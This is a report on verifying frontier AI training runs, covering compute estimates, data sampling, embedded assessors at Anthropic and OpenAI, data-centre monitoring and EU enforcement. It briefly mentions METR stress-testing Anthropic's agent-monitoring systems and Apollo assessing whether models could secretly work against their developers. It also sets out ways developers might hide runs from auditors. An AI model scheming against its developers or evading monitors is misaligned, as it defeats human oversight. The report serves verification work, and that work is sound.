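An auditor should be most suspicious of the register, because even a close examination of every listed run may not reveal a missing one. The best check is to account for all the chip time at the site. In a year, 50,000 chips provide 438 million chip-hours. If listed runs, customer service, repairs and idle time account for 400 million of them, 38 million remain. At 40% utilisation that is about 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so less than a tenth of the site's chip time could be enough for an unlisted run more than five times the EU's threshold.

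Auditors also need to check test results at the source. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, and METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". An auditor who saw only the summary would have missed this error. METR also criticised the survey's small sample and the way it framed the questions. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

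Interviews can reveal what the documents leave out. An auditor might ask two engineers separately how many attempts failed before the final run, then compare their answers with the register. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists interviews and whistleblower programmes among six ways for countries to check each other's AI development. Both methods are fairly simple and have precedents, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how well those people lie.

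### Three estimates of the same run

Suppose the developer of the illustrative run declares 10^26 FLOP. An auditor can estimate the total from three starting points:

| Starting point | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 6 × 10^12 parameters × 1.67 × 10^13 tokens | 10^26 FLOP |
| Chip-hours | 69.4 million chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 FLOP per second × 40% | 10^26 FLOP |
| Electricity | 117 GWh ÷ 1.2 (PUE) ÷ 1.4 kilowatts = 69.4 million chip-hours, then as above | 10^26 FLOP |

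This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the second and third estimates both use the developer's figure for utilisation. Without that figure, the same 117 GWh fits a wide range of totals:

| Utilisation | Training compute |
|---|---|
| 3.6% | 9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 30% | 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 40% | 10^26 FLOP |
| 50% | 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP |

If the developer had declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP to stay under the EU's threshold, it would have to explain why its chips ran at 3.6% of their peak speed, or what else used the electricity. An auditor can therefore use the meter to detect a gross misstatement, but not to determine whether the run exceeded California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because utilisation rates of 30% and 50% are both plausible and give totals on opposite sides of it. The power per chip is also uncertain. At 1.2 kilowatts instead of 1.4, the same electricity would supply 81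 million chip-hours, or about 1.17 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

Estimating utilisation from a description of the job and the hardware is an open research problem in verification, according to Baker and colleagues. An auditor with access to the training logs can instead calculate it from the recorded throughput. The illustrative run processes about 3.3 million tokens per second, and each token takes 6 × 10^12 FLOP, which gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second, or 40% of the hardware's peak speed.

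The developer also wrote those logs, so the auditor could test them by repeating a short stretch of training from a saved checkpoint on the same chips, then comparing the speed and resulting parameters with those of the original run. Small numerical differences are normal, but the developer would need to explain a large one. An hour on all 50,000 chips would cost about $100,000. The auditor could also count the parameters in the model file.

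Even these checks leave some doubt when a total is close to the threshold, partly because reinforcement learning and synthetic data need separate estimates. A rule could avoid most disputes by covering any run whose plausible range of totals includes the threshold, unless the developer can prove that the true total is below it.

### Sampling the training data

Nobody can read 17 billion documents, but an auditor can learn a lot from a few thousand chosen at random. Suppose 1 document in 1,000 breaks a rule. The chance that 3,000 random documents all follow the rule is then 0.999^3000, or about 5%. An auditor who finds no violations in 3,000 documents can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 breaks the rule. If the auditor finds one violation, the upper limit rises to about 1.6 in 1,000.

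The size of the dataset makes almost no difference if it is much larger than the sample. As a shortcut, the auditor can divide three by the number of clean documents to get the upper limit on the share of documents that break a rule. Showing that fewer than one document in a million breaks a rule would take about 3 million clean documents, which is too many for people to read.

Even a rate of one in 1,000 would mean nearly 17 million documents in the illustrative run. The roughly 500,000 pirated works in Anthropic's copyright settlement would make up only 0.003% of the run's documents, and a sample of 3,000 would have about a 9% chance of including any of them.

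Books are much longer than most web pages, though. If each had 100,000 tokens, those half a million books would supply 0.3% of the run's tokens. An auditor who picked 3,000 random positions in the text, instead of 3,000 random documents, would almost certainly find text from at least one of the books. A standard should therefore specify whether to sample documents or positions in the text, as well as how many.

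Sampling can miss a violation in other ways:

- **Small sources.** A source that supplies 1% of the documents contributes about 30 of the 3,000. If all 30 are clean, up to 10% of that source could still break the rule, so risky sources need their own samples.
- **Mistakes by the checker.** If reviewers notice only 80% of violations, a clean sample of 3,000 supports a limit of 1.25 in 1,000, not 1.
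- **Facts outside the text.** A pirated novel and a purchased one contain the same words. Only download logs and receipts can show which one the developer used.
- **The wrong dataset.** A developer could show the auditor a clean copy and train on another. Before the run, it could deposit a cryptographic hash of the data, a short code that changes if anyone edits the files. This would prevent later edits, and repeating part of the training would help to show that the run used those files.

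Data can also pass every screen for forbidden content and still make a model behave worse.

### What compute providers could check

When a developer rents its chips from a cloud provider, the provider holds some of the evidence. Ansari reports that cloud providers already record chip types, network layout and power draw, in addition to the chip-hours they bill for. An auditor could ask the provider to confirm the chip-hours, much as an accountant asks a bank to confirm a balance.

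Egan and Heim proposed that compute providers check who owns and runs each customer and what it wants the chips for. These checks would make it harder to split a training run among several shell companies. They also proposed automatic warnings when a customer's chip-hours reach set fractions of a regulatory threshold. The provider would not have to read the customer's code or data.

Because the provider doesn't know the utilisation, it would have to set the warnings cautiously. With the chips in the illustrative run, 27.8 million chip-hours is the least that could produce 10^26 FLOP. A warning at half that amount would come on day 12, when the run had used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That would leave a regulator more than six weeks to ask what the customer was doing.

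The warnings would also flag customers who were only running chatbots, since inference uses chip-hours too. Software can help distinguish training from inference using data on power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them against a customer trying to disguise a training run.

A developer could also get round the rule by splitting the work among providers. If it divided the illustrative run equally among three providers, each would record 23 million chip-hours, and none would see enough to know that the run could exceed 10^26 FLOP. But all three would have sent the halfway warning, so a regulator that added up the warnings by customer could still notice. Splitting a run also makes training harder, because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

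These checks can't cover a developer that owns its chips, as xAI does at Colossus. Some providers also have a stake in their customers' success. Amazon, for example, has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies it with chips. An auditor can use provider records as a second source but shouldn't treat them as wholly independent.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested finished or nearly finished models over the internet. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for giving evaluators access to a company's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its own offices. METR tried this first in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research,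 another safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They couldn't question the model involved, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Both companies agreed to longer arrangements in the autumn:

| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, with a team of six | Internal tools, at a level similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | METR publishes its findings, but Anthropic can require redactions |
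| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers; six people for four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and staff | Two reports, with possible redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, the model's output during training and tests, and monitoring records from that run | Independent publication, with possible redactions and delays |
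| Transluce at OpenAI | Judge OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks from early December | A handful of models, their written reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts | One report, with possible redactions and nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitor and debug training by studying models' internal workings | Model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

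Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can require redactions in agreed categories and decides what falls into them. METR's first large report from inside the company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR had the right to tell readers that it had done so.

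The assessors still learned things that outsiders could not. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work that included about fifteen staff interviews and access to internal data on training compute. METR could also compare private and public versions of the same document. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. The private version added that a factor of two was plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. The public statement may have been true, but it left out how close the estimate was to two.

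OpenAI's terms are tighter. OpenAI announced the four agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Transluce also wrote, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. It can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

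The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit, because outsiders know least about these models. The public won't see Transluce's full findings, but someone outside OpenAI's management will, because Transluce will give them to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Apollo's restrictions affect interviews most. Apollo can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's statements quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If an engineer described a skipped safety test but had left no record of it, OpenAI could keep the account out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then say only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, Apollo calls its right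 to explain such limits essential. However, OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

These assessments are mostly about how models behave and whether safeguards work. They do not cover copyright, electricity use or compute thresholds, but an auditor with similar access could check all three.

### Who appoints and pays the auditor?

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its October assessment, though it used free tokens from the company. OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce either, but covers its computing costs and provides equipment and desks. Working unpaid removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the companies still choose their assessors, and OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team.

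Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can end its access at any time, and METR would fail the independence rules for accountants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR has also publicly rejected Anthropic's evidence, which counts against the harshest version of this criticism. Gyges is still right about the balance of power. Anthropic compares METR's team to resident bank examiners, but American bank examiners work for public agencies, and a bank can't send them away.

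Goodfire is further from an auditor's role. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

The law has started to require outside checks but has not settled this problem. Charnock and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice calls for independent external evaluators, and that Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance. A developer that picks its own auditor can avoid strict ones, and an auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient.

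It would be better if a regulator appointed the auditor and developers paid into a common fund. Ten auditors at $400,000 a year each would cost $4 million a year, about 3% of the cost of the chip time for the illustrative run. Finding experts without ties to the companies is harder than finding the money. Apollo, for example, had done several joint studies with OpenAI before its pilot. Those studies gave it useful knowledge, but also a relationship to protect. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

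### Who writes the standards?

An auditor also needs a standard for how much evidence is enough. For the illustrative run, the standard would state how far the three compute estimates may differ, how to draw the data sample and what to conclude if a log is missing. Without it, a developer could pass one audit and fail another on the same records. EconoTimes reported a similar point about model tests from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, who said that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare.

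So far, companies and evaluators have written most of the rules for assessments themselves. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. In September OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use, but the principle needs a deadline, or the company could hold back an embarrassing report indefinitely.

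In Europe, two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write technical standards to support the AI Act. Their committees include employees of companies that will have to follow those standards. These employees know the technology, but they have an interest in making the standards cheap to meet. The European Ombudsman issued findings on the EU's AI standards in November 2026.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has done some of the preparatory work. In October 2025 it released six expert studies on topics including compute thresholds, modified models and safety benchmarks. The studies cover how to classify and assess models, so someone still has to turn their methods into instructions for an audit.

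### Protecting trade secrets

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic cites compute and training information as examples of what it keeps private for commercial reasons. An auditor needs this information to check whether a training run exceeded a compute threshold. The auditor could inspect it at the developer's office and publicly report only whether the run was above the threshold. The regulator could receive the full calculation in confidence.

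Charnock and colleagues suggest further protections, such as supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take away, vetting them and making them wait before joining a competitor. They also want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every quarter and to say whether redactions affected their conclusions. Quarterly reports are too slow for a 58-day run, so an auditor would also need a way to report a serious problem to the regulator immediately.

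Attackers also target auditors. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public AI models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An organisation that held the training records of several competing developers would be a much more attractive target. This is a good reason for each developer to keep its own raw records and for auditors to keep only their notes and the hashes.

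## Can regulators monitor the large training facilities?

Companies can leave facilities out of their records, so a regulator needs its own list of the sites where large runs could take place. It also needs some way to learn what happens inside them.

### How many sites are there?

In late November 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, the power available to computing equipment. The five largest, all in the United States, had 28% of it.

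| Site | Owner | IT power, megawatts | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 |

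One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. The chips in the illustrative run are about as fast as an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, so the run uses roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents. In principle, Colossus 2 could finish the run in two days and Horinger in 36 days.

The table includes Horinger because it is one of the largest sites in China, though it has only about 5.5% of Colossus 2's computing power. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) put the share at 7%, before Epoch AI raised its figure for Colossus 2. Horinger needs about two and a half times as much power per H100-equivalent as Colossus 2, so a regulator can't convert a site's megawatts into compute without knowing which chips it has.

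Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the list of 99 sites covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. In the United States, the list mostly includes sites that should eventually reach about 100 megawatts. The illustrative run's equipment draws 70 megawatts, so the run could take place at a site too small for the list. Monitoring the listed sites looks more manageable, since 37 of them are in Texas, Ohio, Virginia, Nebraska and Iowa.

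The largest sites also change quickly. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle first and listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. Later that month, the figure for Colossus 2 was 300 megawatts higher. Developers can also train one model across many sites, which weakens the premise that monitoring a few facilities is enough.

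### What outsiders can see

In satellite images, a large AI data centre looks different from a warehouse because it has rows of cooling units, backup generators and a substation. Epoch AI uses the cooling units to estimate power:

IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But the method produced an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because the analysts had mistaken one type of cooling unit for another. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so if it estimates 70 megawatts,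 the true figure could easily be anywhere from 50 to 98.

Huawei's Horinger campus shows how much an analyst can learn from a few pictures. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, but one has so few cooling towers that it probably holds no powerful AI chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) reports that moving fans left coloured smears in a June 2025 image, a sign that one building was running. In March 2026, water vapour was rising from its cooling towers. Cottier and Bye estimated the number of chips from the buildings' power and the models Huawei had been selling about four months before each building opened. Their estimate is about 113,000 chips, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

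Other public sources help to check the images. Permits for backup generators often state their number and capacity, and grid operators sometimes announce large new connections. American local governments put many permits online, but other countries may publish much less. Chip sales help to check estimates of total computing capacity. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), though that count relied on financial reports and analysts' estimates.

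Satellite images are cheap, at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of xAI's first Colossus site and a data centre in the United Arab Emirates with the companies' announcements, and found inconsistencies. A regulator could use the same method to check whether a site had opened earlier than its owner declared.

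Images are much weaker evidence that a site doesn't exist. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside and can still hold tens of thousands of AI chips. A government determined to hide a cluster could put it underground or inside another kind of building.

### What they can't see

An outsider may not even know which company is using a site. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, but Anthropic uses it. For a site in Inner Mongolia with 221 megawatts of IT power, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) says only that the chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A regulator that questioned the building's owner could be asking the wrong company.

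It is even harder to determine what type of work a data centre does. TechNode (2026), citing people familiar with the plan, reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia and use them only for inference. If DeepSeek later decided to train models there, the building would look the same from above.

Satellite images also cannot show whether a developer has tested its model, blocked internet access or obtained its data lawfully. Even a large run can go unnoticed among a site's other work. The illustrative run would use only 3.4% of Colossus 2's capacity over 58 days.

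### Why false alarms matter

Training often draws high, steady power for weeks, so a regulator with access to a site's meter might try to detect training from its power use. However, climate simulations and other scientific computing can show a similar pattern. Ansari found no published study that gives a false-positive rate for detecting training this way. The classifiers that reached 95% accuracy used other signals as well as power use.

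Even an accurate detector can produce many false alarms, because covered training runs are rare. If 10 of 200 clusters were carrying out covered runs, a detector with 95% sensitivity would catch 9.5 of them on average. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it would also flag an average of 9.5 of the other 190, so about half its alarms would be false.

| Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Covered runs found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
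|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 9.5 | 1.9 | 17% |
| 95% | 5% | 9.5 | 9.5 | 50% |
| 95% | 20% | 9.5 | 38 | 80% |
| 50% | 5% | 5 | 9.5 | 66% |

The last row shows that if developers disguised their runs, the test might find half as many of them and raise just as many false alarms. Repeating the test can also produce more false alarms. If a regulator tested every cluster once a month and the errors were independent, an innocent cluster would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

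Whether a 5% false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on what regulators do after an alarm. Asking 19 companies for their job logs would be cheap. Halting nine or ten wrongly flagged clusters for a day, each the size of the one in the illustrative run, would waste about $23 million of chip time. Until someone measures the error rates, power data can justify questions or a visit, but not a penalty or an automatic shutdown.

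### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues consider a case that is harder than domestic regulation: rival governments agree to limit AI, and each suspects the other of cheating. Each government would declare its large clusters and the work done on them. The other would have to check that the declared work happened, that it met the rules, that the clusters did nothing else on a large scale, and that there were no hidden clusters. A cheating government would exploit whichever check was weakest. The researchers describe six layers of verification, each of which could in theory cover all four checks.

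The first layer uses security features in the AI chips. With secure boot, a chip runs only approved system software, and that software could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. Inspectors might need to see only whether the work followed the rules, so the developer could keep its secrets. But the features in today's chips are probably not secure enough to stop a determined government, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A stricter version would prevent chips from running forbidden work. This is much more intrusive because whoever controlled the approvals could disable another country's computers.

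Network taps would be separate devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips. A trusted computer would compare the sample with what the declared work should produce, but nobody has yet worked out how to make this comparison reliably. The strongest taps would require manufacturers to redesign hardware next to the chips. Taps farther away would be easier to add but would capture less traffic. Either kind would handle very sensitive data, so both governments would have to examine the devices for hidden spying functions.

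The third layer combines sensors with reruns of declared work. Sensors would measure power, heat or electromagnetic signals to estimate how much work the chips had done. Inspectors would rerun random pieces of the declared work to verify the declarations, then check whether that work accounted for all the activity the sensors had detected. The sensors reveal little about a model, but rerunning the work requires the model's code, data and parameters. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this in a jointly guarded facility, where the inspectors control the computers and the inspected country controls what leaves the building.

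This layer also needs more research, and measurement errors could hide a lot of training. If inspectors couldn't account for 5% of Colossus 2's chip time over a year, the missing time would be enough for nine illustrative runs.

Whistleblower programmes could start much sooner. Employees would confidentially read what their employer had declared and tell inspectors if it was false. Regular in-person meetings would make it harder for a government to silence employees, and rewards could encourage them to speak. Intrusion would be modest if employees could report only violations of the agreement.

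OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With 20 carefully chosen people, the chance would be 18%. As AI takes over more of the research, a secret project may need fewer people.

Interviews, the fifth layer, could expose a violation even if no staff member meant to reveal it. Inspectors would compare staff members' answers for inconsistencies, as an auditor would, and could keep to an agreed list of topics to protect trade secrets. Interviews could start soon, but a well-prepared group can lie consistently. Better lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

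The sixth layer is national intelligence, which uses human sources, intercepted messages and hacking. Governments already gather intelligence this way, and it can work without the cooperation of the country being monitored. It is also the most hostile layer and has no agreed limits. A country that discovers a hidden cluster may be unable to prove it to others without exposing its source, and countries with small intelligence services would have to trust those with large ones.

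Baker and colleagues call the six layers largely independent, but this seems optimistic for the three that rely on people, because a small, loyal team would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and spying all at once. The three technical layers would not share that weakness, but they aren't ready.

A national regulator can usually trust the chipmaker, demand documents and question staff under its own laws, so it could rely on simpler checks than two rival governments would accept from each other.

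### Which hardware is ready?

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware. These examples show how readiness varies:

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring, physical inspections, export controls |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Software that checks a chip's location, a registry of chips |
| Needs research and development | On-chip counters that a cheat can't alter, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, switches that disable unlicensed chips |
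| Speculative | Chips that start a large run only after several governments approve it, built-in limits on data exchange between chips |

The mechanisms that rival governments would need most are among the least ready. A trustworthy on-chip counter would be especially useful, because it could measure training compute without anyone guessing how heavily the chips were used. Nvidia's H100 chip already counts its operations, but Nvidia built those counters for debugging, and the chip's firmware can access them.

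Security hardware would need little space on a chip, but it could take years to deploy. One design would scatter 10,000 security blocks of about 40,000 transistors each across the chip, using only 0.5% of an H100's transistors in total. Development could take 18 months to four years, and the new chips would need another four years to become common enough for monitoring. If development started in April 2026, they would reach that point between late 2031 and 2034. Meanwhile, chip manufacturing may spread to more companies and countries, which would make it harder to get every maker to include this hardware.

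### Inspectors on site

Inspectors could already visit these facilities to count chips, compare serial numbers with purchase records, follow the network cables, read the job logs and question staff. If four inspectors spent two weeks a year at each of the 99 sites Epoch AI lists, the work would require about 18 full-time staff. Two weeks is enough to count the chips, but a developer could complete several 58-day runs between annual visits. The largest sites would need permanent inspectors, or cameras and sensors that keep working between visits.

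Nuclear safeguards are the usual model. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps accounts of declared nuclear material and sends inspectors to check them. It also uses tamper-evident cameras, satellite images and environmental samples. Inspectors examine the design of a facility, sometimes during construction, to check for hidden rooms or pipes. All these methods except environmental sampling have a fairly direct equivalent in a data centre.

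The comparison with nuclear inspections fails when inspectors try to find out what the chips have been doing. Enriching uranium can leave particles that inspectors collect on a cloth, but a training run leaves only digital records, which the operator can alter or delete. Diverting uranium to a weapon also leaves a shortage in the accounts, whereas chips can switch from running a chatbot to training a prohibited model without leaving their racks, so counting them would not reveal the change.

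The IAEA also has a stable threshold to plan around, the 8 kilograms of plutonium it treats as roughly enough for a bomb. But the compute needed for a given AI capability falls every year, so an inspection system that was precise enough in 2026 might miss dangerous runs a few years later.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer match in one respect, because ordinary factories make chemicals with both peaceful and military uses. Its inspectors visit about 240 industrial sites in a normal year, more than twice the number on Epoch AI's list. Under "managed access", a company can cover equipment or switch off screens to protect trade secrets, as long as it shows in another way that it is complying. Inspections of data centres could follow similar rules.

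The convention also lets one country demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another, called a challenge inspection. Inspectors must give at least 12 hours' notice, and the host can take up to 108 hours after they arrive to let them into the site. Traces of a chemical may remain after five days, but an operator can stop a training job in seconds and delete its files soon after. AI inspectors would need faster access, or logs stored where the operator couldn't change them. No country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so a right to demand one may be of little use if governments are afraid to exercise it.

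The two treaties also have different aims from most proposed AI rules. Chemical inspectors look for weapons that nobody may possess. A training run is usually legal, so AI inspectors who found a large one would still have to check whether the developer had followed the conditions.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that greater physical access can often make up for immature technology. To verify a ban on runs above an agreed size, they would:

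1. Locate the AI chips, through declarations and inspections or by following them from the factory.
2. Exclude facilities that couldn't support a large run.
3. Check how the remaining facilities used their chips, until too few unexplained chip-hours were left for a violation.

Regulators would track chips rather than rely on finding secret data centres, because only a few factories make advanced chips and a hidden site may be hard to detect. After inspectors had counted the chips, security cameras could show whether any were moved.

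The last step is very demanding at a large site. To prove that it didn't complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, a site with the illustrative run's chips must leave fewer than 27.8 million chip-hours unexplained, the minimum for such a run:

| Site and limit | Chip-hours in a year | Share the site must explain |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 chips, 10^26 FLOP | 438 million | 94% |
| Colossus 2, 10^26 FLOP | 12.9 billion | 99.8% |
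| Colossus 2, 10^28 FLOP | 12.9 billion | 78% |

Nobody has shown that inspectors could account for 99.8% of a site's work when a government is trying to deceive them. The method is much more promising for a high limit that applies only to enormous runs. Runs covered by thresholds like California's or the EU's are too small a share of the work at the largest sites for this method to work, so a regulator would need people with access to the developer's records.

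Scher and Thiergart also suggest a way to reduce how much computing work inspectors have to classify. A site could divide its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still answer users' questions in text but would be inefficient for a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without reading any code. But the company couldn't easily switch those chips to training, even for a permitted run, so it would probably accept the arrangement only for chips it meant to keep on inference.

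### Where are the chips?

American export controls restrict which countries can buy advanced chips. Ansari notes that the controls themselves provide no way to verify where a chip goes after it is sold, and that smugglers have moved chips through third countries. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires chips to report their location. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, proposed location checks for exported chips. That December, Nvidia announced monitoring software that can show where chips are, but customers choose whether to install it.

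Location checks use the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge, which the chip answers using a secret key. If the reply arrives within 4 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 1,200 kilometres, so the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. A slow reply may mean that the chip is far away or that the network is busy. Brass and Aarne, whose study Ansari cites, estimated that several dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

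The secret key is the weak point. If smugglers extracted it, a computer in a permitted country could answer for a chip somewhere else. A location rule therefore needs a security standard for the key and inspectors to test a sample of chips. The rule might also have to specify what happens when a chip stops answering, since the chip could be broken, switched off or on its way to another country.

A registry would have to include chips already in use, many of which changed hands before anyone planned to track them. The 50,000 chips in the illustrative run are equivalent to about 1 in 300 of the world's chips as of January 2026, so even a registry that was 99% complete could miss enough for three such runs at once. The registry would also have to add new chips as they are sold. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, as Josh You found in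 *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

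## Who would enforce the rules, and what would deter a breach?

Once an auditor or inspector has found a breach, someone needs the legal power to act on it. For general-purpose models in the EU, the European Commission has had that power since 2 August 2026, and its AI Office handles most of the enforcement. In California, the attorney general has the power to act but has to persuade a court.

### The AI Office's powers

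| Power | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Information requests | Demanding documents and answers about a model | The developer writes the answers |
| Evaluations | Testing a model, directly or through outside experts | The AI Office needs people who can do it |
| Measures | Requesting compliance or safeguards, or restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model | Safeguards require a serious, substantiated concern after an evaluation |
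| Fines | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The breach must be intentional or negligent |

The European Commission's *Article 101* gives four grounds for a fine: breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer a request or answering it falsely, ignoring a requested measure, and refusing access to a model. A developer that understated its training compute in reply to a request could therefore be fined for that alone, without the AI Office having to show that the model was dangerous.

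The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the Commission wide powers to evaluate models. The Commission can demand a model's parameters, its source code and any level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did. OpenAI's embedded assessors, by contrast, get the access OpenAI agrees to give them. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contract they have had with the developer in at least the previous 12 months, which could make it harder for OpenAI's assessors to qualify.

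None of these powers expressly covers stopping a training run. *Article 93* allows the European Commission to request "mitigation measures", which might include a pause in training. In urgent cases the Commission can also order interim measures before it opens a formal case. The regulation's only example is keeping a model off the market, but the wording allows others. A developer would probably challenge an order to halt a run, and no court has yet decided whether the Commission can issue one.

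The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. The five years restart whenever it requests information or access, invites the developer to a formal dialogue or opens proceedings, but the total is normally limited to ten years. If a breach ended with the illustrative run in March 2027, the Commission could fine the developer until March 2032, or until March 2037 if it kept investigating. It would then have another five years to collect the money. These rules for models are final. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a similar draft from October 2026 for certain AI systems, such as those built into very large online platforms.

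A long time limit helps when a breach is discovered late, but it also means a case can outlast the model it concerns. Full enforcement for models already on the market before August 2025 starts only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

### From requests to a possible case

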